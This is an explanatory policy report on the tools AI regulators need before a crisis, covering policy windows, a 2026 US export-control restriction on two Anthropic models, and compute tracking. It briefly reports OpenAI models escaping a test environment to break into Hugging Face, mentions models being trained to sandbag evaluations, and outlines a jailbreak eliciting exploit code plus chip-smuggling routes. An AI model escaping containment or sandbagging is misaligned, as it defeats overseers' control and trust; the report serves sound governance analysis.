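# Technical tools that AI regulators need before a crisis: what exists, how mature it is, and what past emergencies show

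## Why would the tools have to exist before the crisis?

Besides laws, governments that want to regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) need tools to find out who is training a powerful model, measure the computing power it uses, test what it can do, stop it if it proves dangerous, and check that its developer follows the rules. By the end of 2026, some of these tools were in regular use and others existed only as proposals.

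Timing matters because a serious AI incident could open a policy window. This is a short period, often after a shock, when a government can pass measures that were politically impossible before. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. Developers train and run them using large amounts of compute, or computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres.

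### Kingdon's account of the policy window

The American political scientist John Kingdon introduced the idea of the policy window in 1984, based on US federal policymaking on health care and transport. He treated a politician noticing a problem, officials drawing up options and the politician picking the best one as three separate "streams" that can run in any order, rather than as the fixed sequence described in textbooks (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016, *Multiple streams analysis*).

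In the problem stream, an issue gains attention, often because of a sudden event. In the policy stream, researchers, congressional staff, budget officials and interest groups circulate and revise proposals. The proposals that survive look technically workable, affordable, and acceptable to specialists, the public and elected officials. In the politics stream, a swing in the national mood or a change of government may give policymakers the motive and opportunity to act. A policy window opens when all three streams meet.

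Attention to a problem can shift overnight, while a workable proposal for major change takes far longer to develop. So Kingdon expected people with a proposal to develop it early and then look for a problem to attach it to. In his words, "advocates lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". He also argued that attention to a problem may rise and last only when policymakers know that a solution exists, a claim Cairney and Zahariadis call partly counter-intuitive. If so, a working tool is ready to use when attention rises and also helps to sustain that attention.

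### How long do windows stay open?

Cairney and Zahariadis write that most policy windows close before anyone has used them, and DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe them as often fleeting. According to Commons Library's summary of Kingdon's work, windows close because the problem seems fixed, the crisis passes, a key person leaves, or no single proposal emerges. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) adds that when an agenda is managed badly, windows can close before viable solutions have enough evidence behind them.

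These statements are general, and measurements are scarcer. The best figures here concern American gun laws. According to *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity*, a chapter in an open textbook on public administration, support for stricter laws can jump by up to 20% after a mass shooting, but public interest generally fades within a month. Gun control is an unusually partisan issue and the figures cover only one country, so interest may fade at a different rate elsewhere or on other issues.

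AI has already had a slower window of its own. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 drew politicians' attention to the subject, and campaigners spent about two years trying to use the opening. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) judged that the window had been too small for their ambitions. California's safety bill SB 1047 had failed, and President Biden's executive order on AI was in danger. The European Union had passed its AI Act, though with serious political downsides. Leicht counted the new government institutes for testing AI as the main success because they had built expertise and met little resistance.

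Nobody can calculate an average window length from such cases, because there is no agreed way to date when a window opens and closes. Cairney and Zahariadis report a count of at least 311 studies that applied Kingdon's framework between 2000 and 2014. Few of those studies kept closely to his original concepts, and Cairney and Zahariadis ask whether the framework can be more than a flexible metaphor. "A few weeks" is therefore a planning assumption. It seems reasonable for the peak of public pressure, but legislation may take much longer to pass, as the pressure falls.

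### The timing argument

Political will can appear within days, but a method for measuring compute, a trained team of testers or a common format for company data takes months at best and often years to develop. If the work starts only then, the political will is likely to have faded before the tools are ready.

A government can shorten part of this delay by paying for contractors or borrowing staff from companies. But it cannot recover records of a training run that the developer never kept, however much it spends. A chip register that opens after a crisis will also miss chips already sold unless their owners come forward.

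Lawmaking adds its own delay. Dario Amodei (2026) points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI changes beyond recognition in that time. As chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, Amodei has an obvious interest in how governments regulate his industry, but this point is hard to dispute.

A government that lacks the right tools in a crisis will probably act anyway. Chatham House, the London policy institute, argues that crises have often led to some form of governance, though not reliably a good one, and that its quality depends heavily on earlier institutional and technical preparation. In June 2026, US government action took two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days. Rasser (2026) responded in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* by calling for options between inaction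 and a shutdown.

The case against acting early is serious, and Amodei himself presents much of it. Regulators often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. In 2023 and 2024 the form of the risks was still unclear, so detailed laws might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Leicht adds a political objection. Campaigners who want rules on abilities that models do not yet have must describe the harm vividly, and they lose credibility when it is late.

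Both objections are much stronger against binding rules than against building the capacity to apply them. A government can train testers without deciding which models to ban. The objections still apply to some tools. A test for help with biological weapons is of little use if the crisis involves a model that breaks into computer networks, but a record of who holds large numbers of chips would be useful in either case. Regulators therefore have a reason to start with the tools that depend least on correctly predicting the next incident.

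### What past warning shots suggest

*When Have Warning Shots Led to International Agreements?*, a study in The Option Space, a newsletter by staff of the Safe AI Forum, compares the timing argument with history. A "warning shot" here is any event that makes an extreme future risk vivid to politicians and the public. The study works through four main cases: the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, the damage to the ozone layer and the COVID-19 pandemic. It derives five conditions under which an agreement seems more likely:

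- an established body with technical expertise and the standing to convene states
- clear evidence of what caused the harm
- harm that crosses borders
- political incentives that favour cooperation
- technical or policy solutions ready for quick use

The ozone case best fits the argument that tools must exist before a crisis. Scientists set out the threat in 1974, and industry held off regulation for a decade. When researchers discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, the UN Environment Programme already had a framework for negotiation, and the chemical company DuPont had profitable substitutes for the harmful gases. States concluded the Montreal Protocol in 1987. After Chernobyl, states took less than five months to agree two binding conventions, one on early notification and one on assistance. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already had the experts and treaty drafters,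 and the Soviet Union was already a member. By comparison, the treaty banning landmines took 14 months, even with fast-track diplomacy.

The other two cases limit the lesson. Three Mile Island led to major reforms inside the United States but no treaty, because the harm stayed within one country. However, within nine months the American nuclear industry had set up a body to inspect its own plants, and this became the model for a worldwide association after Chernobyl. The World Health Organization and rules for pandemics existed before COVID-19, but they were not enough when governments' incentives diverged. The agreement prompted by the pandemic took more than three years to negotiate, has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States.

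Four main cases are weak evidence. The Option Space chose them because they are well documented, separate in time, often cited in debates on AI and different in outcome, which is reasonable for forming a hypothesis but not for testing one. It also drew its five conditions from the same events it uses to illustrate them. The conditions overlap too. The "ready-made solution" for Chernobyl, for example, was largely the IAEA's ability to draft treaties, which also counts under the first condition. The study presents its findings as a rough map that cannot predict outcomes. It also explains international agreements, whereas a single country could license models or inspect data centres without one. The cases support only the modest conclusion that much of the machinery already existed in the two cases where states moved fastest, and that machinery alone is not enough, as COVID-19 shows.

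### The request from inside the AI companies

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement addressed to the US government. It had 1,134 signatories that day (Stan, 2026) and more than 1,200 by the next (Nolan, 2026). They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety work at Google. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies.

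The signatories argue that AI may soon automate AI research, making its abilities grow faster than people can understand or control them. Society may then need to gain time, but competition keeps any single company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories also write that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

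The statement followed a breach in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. It did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the people behind it, told Nolan that they wanted the option to slow down but did not want a pause.

People who build frontier models are well placed to know whether anyone could verify a slowdown across their industry, and notably, competitors agreed on the answer. But they also have an interest in rules that bind their rivals. The larger weakness is that the statement is vague, as Nolan also remarked. It names no tool, so a government that wanted to grant the request would first have to work out what to build.

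The White House also lacked the political will to act. In September 2026, President Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is" (Gold, 2026, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*). His administration had a framework for frontier models by then, but it was still unpublished in mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

### Five jobs for the first weeks

A more exact list of tools follows from what a regulator would have to do after an incident.

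In a crisis, a regulator would have to learn what happened. For that, companies need a duty and a channel to report incidents, and they need to have kept logs of what the model did.

The regulator would have to find out who has the compute to build or run a similar model. Compute accounting means measuring and recording how much compute a developer has and how much went into a given model. Training compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Laws usually define a frontier model by a threshold in this unit. Calculating the total requires the number of chips, their speed, the share of that speed they averaged and how long they ran. For example, if a developer runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second but averages 40% of that, the total is 10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds,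 or about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

Then someone has to test the model. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The evaluations discussed here mainly test for dangerous abilities and conduct. Government units that do this work include the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

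Once the regulator has results, it must permit the model or stop it. Under licensing, a developer may not train or release a model until an authority has approved it. A company can switch off a model already in use if it runs only on servers the company controls. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its trained parameters, and the company cannot withdraw the downloaded copies.

Finally, the regulator has to check that companies, or other countries, comply. Verification means doing this without relying on their word. In one technique, called recomputation, inspectors rerun a sample of the declared work on trusted machines and see whether the results match.

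| Job | Type of tool | What has to exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Learn what happened | Incident reporting | Logs, a reporting duty, staff who can read technical reports |
| Find who has the compute | Chip records and compute accounting | Records of sales and use, an agreed counting method |
| Test the model | Evaluations | Test sets, skilled testers, secure access, results from earlier models |
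| Permit or stop it | Licensing and shutdown procedures | Legal powers, criteria for a decision, contacts at developers and data centres |
| Check compliance | Verification | Trusted equipment, inspection rights, stored samples of declared work |

The jobs depend on one another, so one missing tool can undermine several good ones. A regulator that cannot trace a model's copies cannot be sure it has stopped them all, and if nobody can check a licence condition, the regulator has to take the licensee's word that it is being met.

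### Five grades of maturity

To say that the world "lacks" a tool is too coarse for planning, because a published idea and a half-tested device need different kinds of work. Five grades separate the stages:

1. On paper: someone has described the tool, but nobody has built a working version.
2. Prototype: a working version exists and its makers have tried it in a laboratory or on a small scale.
3. Pilot: real companies or authorities are trying it under real conditions, for a limited time or with few participants.
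4. In use voluntarily: organisations use it in their normal work, but may refuse or stop.
5. In use with legal force: a law or binding order requires its use, and an authority can act against those who refuse.

The grade records how far a tool has got in practice, not how good it is, since a law can require a test that measures the wrong thing. The same tool can also have different grades in different fields. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to verify safety commitments, and Amodei committed Anthropic to doing so. Government supervisors already work inside some banks in a similar way. For AI, the proposal alone would be graded as on paper. Evaluators working inside a company with its consent would raise the grade to pilot or voluntary use, and only a legal requirement would take it to the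 fifth.

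## What did the US government do when it had to act on AI models in June 2026?

In June 2026 the US government decided that two AI models already on sale were a security risk. It had no procedure for handling them, so it used export law, and both models went offline worldwide. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes this as apparently the first real test of how Washington handles a frontier model's risks.

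### From Mythos to the executive order

Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos in early April but did not release it to the public. Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe", according to *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026). Anthropic gave access only to Project Glasswing, a group of selected companies and agencies that used the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

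The only working control in April was therefore a company's own list of who could use its model. The White House did intervene informally, reportedly stalling Anthropic's plan to give more firms access, partly because of a shortage of compute (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026, *The Next Mythos Moments*). Under President Biden, the Commerce Department had a scheme for collecting the results of red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave, but President Trump's administration dropped it in January 2025, according to Just Security.

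Voluntary testing partly filled the gap. On 5 May the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as reported in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Anthropic had already been working with government testers for nearly two years. Such agreements let officials examine a model but do not by themselves give anyone the power to stop it.

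Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May, but the White House postponed the ceremony over fears for American competitiveness. The version he signed on 2 June cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of models' abilities in cyberattack and defence, with a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models crossed it. Within the same 60 days, agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

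Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised compulsory licensing. But the order left agencies' existing legal powers intact, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them to require a licence.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to Glasswing partners.

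At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to the passage quoted in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times, Anthropic would need an individual licence to export or transfer either model to any destination worldwide, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply.

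The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not Americans. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it blocked all users because the letter took effect immediately and it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since a foreign national in California was covered too. Many users also never log in to Anthropic's site. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that companies build models into internal tools and automated agents, which pass along requests from staff of any nationality. To comply more narrowly, Anthropic would have needed to verify the identity of each user, including those using its models through customers' systems.

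The shutdown also cut off people the government had reason to help. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, and the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Cyber defenders in allied countries lost access too.

### Did export law reach this far?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can privately notify a company, through an "is informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect without public consultation. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*), but using one against a particular frontier model was new.

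Lutnick cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this odd, because the regulation concerns users from specific countries, including China and Russia, while the letter applied to foreigners of almost every kind. Lutnick also relied on 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

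A harder question was whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer, while the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, stay on the company's servers. BIS had said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

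The government could reply that access to a model may leak some of its technology, because a rival can put huge numbers of questions to the model and train its own system on the answers, a method called "distillation". Harvard Law Review doubts that this is enough, because export rules do not treat handing over a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back to its source code. Rozenshtein found the legal framework more plausible and suggested that some answers, such as help with a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. But he noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export law, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already clearly covered it.

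Export law allowed the department to act only against foreigners, even though an American criminal could exploit the reported weakness in Fable 5 as easily as a foreign spy could. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* concludes that the letter probably targeted foreign nationals because export control was the only legal tool immediately available.

### What evidence did the decision rest on?

A report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, prompted the government to act. The researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. They worded their requests so that Fable 5 identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

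In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable. He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused. An official quoted by Fox Business blamed the controls on the company's reaction to the warning (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

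Anthropic disputed almost all of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued the same evening, said that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak and that the letter contained no details of the security concern. The government, the UK AISI and private testers had helped attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, and none had found a method that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that no company could release a frontier model if one narrow jailbreak were reason enough for a recall.

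Anthropic later repeated Amazon's tests on other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight it tried could write the same demonstration code. If these results are right, the restriction denied a foreign intelligence service little that it could not get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran these comparisons in its own defence, and they cover only what Amazon's researchers had got the model to produce. Someone could still have developed the technique further.

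In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. According to S&P Global (2026), he pointed to CAISI when members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, but he did not describe a test result. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after the company improved them, and agreed each time that they were extraordinarily strong. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though CAISI may have judged the safeguards strong while other officials still thought the remaining risk was too high. Neither side has published enough to show whether that happened.

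### No agreed threshold and no quick appeal

The benchmark Trump had ordered was not due until 1 August. Even if it had been ready, it would have been only partly useful, because it was meant to measure how capable a model was at cyberattack. The June dispute was over how well the safeguards contained that capability and how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government should act.

Anthropic acknowledged that the industry had no agreed way to grade jailbreaks and that governments had no agreed standard for when to intervene. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting one with four criteria:

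- how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it unlocks
- how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone else could find it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. People who agree on the facts could still dispute those scores, because someone has to judge what counts as an existing tool and how widely a technique might apply.

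Anthropic could apply for a licence, but the application would go to the department that had imposed the restriction. Kessler said that an "is informed" letter does not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications need. Even Congress could see little of the procedure. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked for the technical evaluations, the criteria for restoring access and the name of whoever would decide, and they asked whether Anthropic had first received a chance to fix the problem.

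A company called Legion Legaltech filed a lawsuit on 23 June, but courts work slowly when a model is already offline. Anthropic got its models back online by negotiating.

### How the restriction ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, after several virtual meetings. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for approved organisations, including their foreign employees, as reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). This avoided the nationality problem, because Anthropic only had to know which organisation a customer belonged to. Fable 5 stayed restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time.

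The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and compute for testing and research.

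| Step in 2026 | Tool that existed | Tool that was missing | What took its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| April: limited release of Mythos | Anthropic's list of trusted partners | A federal procedure for deciding on release | The company's judgement and informal White House pressure |
| 5 May: testing agreements | Voluntary testing by government staff | A rule on what follows from a bad result | Talks with the developer |
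| 2 June: executive order | A plan for up to 30 days of early access | The benchmark and threshold, due by 1 August | Case-by-case judgement |
| 12 June: restriction | Export-control letters | A clear power to suspend a model for all users, and a way to check nationality | A licence requirement for foreigners, then a worldwide shutdown by Anthropic |
| 26–30 June: removal | Technical talks and a retrained classifier | Published criteria for lifting the restriction, and a quick independent review | The Commerce Secretary's discretion |

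Government testing was in use but voluntary, the threshold existed only on paper, and the one tool with legal force came from another field. That tool got the models offline within hours, but the speed depended on Anthropic running them on servers it controlled and choosing to obey at once.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that Mythos was in some ways an easy case. Software companies with early access could repair flaws before attackers found them, and a few weeks' head start may have been enough. Vaccines and protective equipment against a biological threat take far longer to prepare. A similar letter also could not recall an open-weight model after its release.

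The government's bad relationship with Anthropic makes it impossible to tell how much missing tools contributed to the outcome. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, the two were in court, and the Defense Secretary publicly celebrated the June restriction. Better tools might not have led to a different or wiser decision if officials preferred to keep their discretion, and Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". The case does show that a government without a suitable power may act within days on an unsettled legal theory.

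### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework was complete by the deadline, but would not say what it contained (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, officials went through the document with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms (Forlini, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). The companies could not scan or photograph it.

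Outsiders' information comes from people at or close to these meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither phrase clearly. Open-weight models are exempt. During the 30-day review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit their own employees' access. Several officials from across the administration would carry out the review, with no single agency in charge.

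By August the government had a procedure for examining models before release, but had still not publicly defined which models it covered. In September, another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework also had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that advanced models cause before release. OpenAI's unreleased models had been involved in such an incident at Hugging Face in July.

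Participation is voluntary, though perhaps not entirely so in practice. Kessler had already told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June order. Companies have good reason to want to read rules that officials may enforce with those tools.

In September, more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy entrenches the largest developers, as Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. A firm that has seen the framework can plan a release around it, while a competitor that hasn't must guess what it contains. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* adds that firms left out of the briefings may not volunteer for a review they know little about.

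The effect on competition is less certain than the complaint suggests. Many smaller companies have no model advanced enough to qualify, and the exemption for open-weight models spares their makers some work. But customers may come to prefer closed models that seem to have government approval, a worry that Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. Nobody has yet measured a loss of sales or investment.

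The White House did not fully defend its secrecy. An official told Axios only that unclassified material need not go to everyone. There are plausible reasons to keep the tests themselves classified. A realistic test of cyberattack skill may contain methods that work against real systems, and a developer who knows the questions could train a model to do well on them, or to do badly and stay below the threshold. These reasons apply to the test questions and perhaps the exact threshold, but they do not explain why a company should be unable to read the rules on confidentiality, deadlines or the choice of trusted partners. Trump's order classified the benchmarking process but not the framework.

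Secret tests also make mistakes harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director helps to set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centres with secure facilities, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. It also recommends that the government publish its criteria for trusted partners. The research centres do not depend on AI companies for money, but they work under contract to the Defense Department. They could probably find a technical error in a classified test, but they would be less able to challenge the officials who use its results.

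## How can a regulator find and count the computing power behind AI?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department knew which company to write to. After a different incident, officials might need to find out who else could train a similar model, or who is running copies of an open-weight one. Either way they would have to look for chips, because training a frontier model uses tens of thousands of them for weeks.

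No government is known to have a complete list of the computing power behind AI. Chip makers, export officials, cloud companies and electricity suppliers each hold part of the information. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues for tracking chips through the supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres. Few companies make AI chips, so there are few places to watch, whereas a secret data centre is hard to detect. Developers can also increasingly train one model across several sites, which makes the size of any single site less informative.

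### Sales records and chip registers

A chip designer such as Nvidia knows how many chips it has shipped and to whom. Many of its customers are server manufacturers or distributors that sell to cloud companies, which rent the chips to developers. Sales records therefore give a good total and identify the largest buyers, but chips become harder to trace with each resale. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, as saying that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export.

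Under a chip register, the maker would record each chip under a unique number, and every later owner would report selling, moving or scrapping it, much as car owners do with a vehicle registry. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) suggested a central register in its 2024 paper *Location Verification for AI Chips*. No government is known to run one, so it remains a proposal.

A regulator would need permission to enter data centres, but no new technology. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could start at once by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed.

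President Biden's executive order of October 2023 would have covered some of the computing power in the United States. It told companies to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, or about 100,000 chips performing 10<sup>15</sup> each. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and American officials now have stronger legal means of learning about chips in Malaysia than about chips in Texas.

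### Export licences

A licence application to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) identifies the exporter and the buyer, and states the quantity, destination and declared use. Some applications now contain more. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, since January 2026 BIS has considered sales to China of certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case, provided that a third party in the United States tests the chips and the exporter has safeguards on customers and remote access. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that exports to a company headquartered in China need a licence even if they go to an office elsewhere. That requirement dates from November 2023, but BIS evidently still thought it necessary to spell it out in May 2026.

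Licences have legal force, but they record only what honest exporters declare. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual way to evade them. A shell company in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through Southeast Asian ports and university purchases.

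The scale of chip smuggling into China is uncertain. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis puts the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. That is about a million chips if each needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. But the 1.5-gigawatt figure rests on the firm's own data. *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treats the smuggling as indisputable but its exact volume as unknown.

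Informants may have information that is missing from the paperwork. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would have BIS reward people who report illegal exports (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026)).

### Who is renting the chips?

IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates three things a regulator may want to check: where a chip is, who is using it and what they are using it for. A developer can use chips without owning any, by renting them from a cloud provider. Cloud providers are the best source on who is using the chips. They know who pays, how many chips the customer rents and for how long, but they may not know who owns the customer or whether it is renting on someone else's behalf.

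Until November 2026, American export law largely did not cover this market, because BIS treated cloud computing as a service. It had done so since 2009, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in a third country. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify their foreign customers and report large training runs, but the Biden administration left office without finalizing the rule.

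The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, narrowed the gap. (The text refers to "Super Intelligence" or "SI" chips because an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence".) Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide a significant amount of compute to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre that later takes on such a customer also needs a licence. Exporters and data centres must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that pick products for online shoppers, are exempt.

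The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files reports, so BIS should receive some data even on shipments that don't need a licence.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of roughly 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At 40% of their peak speed, those chips would need just over a year to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The threshold is therefore far below what a developer would need to train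 a frontier model in a reasonable time.

A customer could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers. The rule adds up compute across "linked" data centres, which share work and data as one system, but each provider sees only its own contracts. Splitting chips this way works better for running existing models than for training a very large one, which is hard to do over slow connections between sites. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to make those connections less of an obstacle.

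Nobody can yet judge how well the rule works. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or stop, and BIS is taking public comments until 19 January. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories may train their models inside China and run them in foreign data centres. If so, the rule would reduce their access to compute but also move more training to China, where American officials have no customer records. Morrison Foerster says BIS has made contestable claims about whether earlier rentals were legal. Providers may therefore hesitate to volunteer what they know about past customers.

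### Checking where a chip is

A location check times a chip's reply to a signal to work out how far away the chip could be. A trusted "landmark" server at a known address sends the signal, and the chip replies with a message signed by a secret key stored inside it, so that another machine cannot reply in its place. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply 4 milliseconds after sending the signal, the chip must be within 600 kilometres, since the signal has to go there and back. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds.

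A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot speed it up, so a quick reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply may only mean that the network is congested, and a chip that never replies may be broken, switched off or in China, so someone has to go and check. Satellite navigation would not work because its signals don't get through data centre walls and are easy to fake.

The method has worked in a demonstration on H100 chips, according to Transformer. Nvidia has also developed optional software that estimates a chip's location from network delays, which it presents as a tool for managing equipment (The Decoder, citing Reuters). Location checks are still a prototype for enforcement, since a customer who means to break the rules will not install optional software.

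IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer reports a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Even the higher estimate is small compared with the price of the chips. The demonstration used ordinary rented cloud servers.

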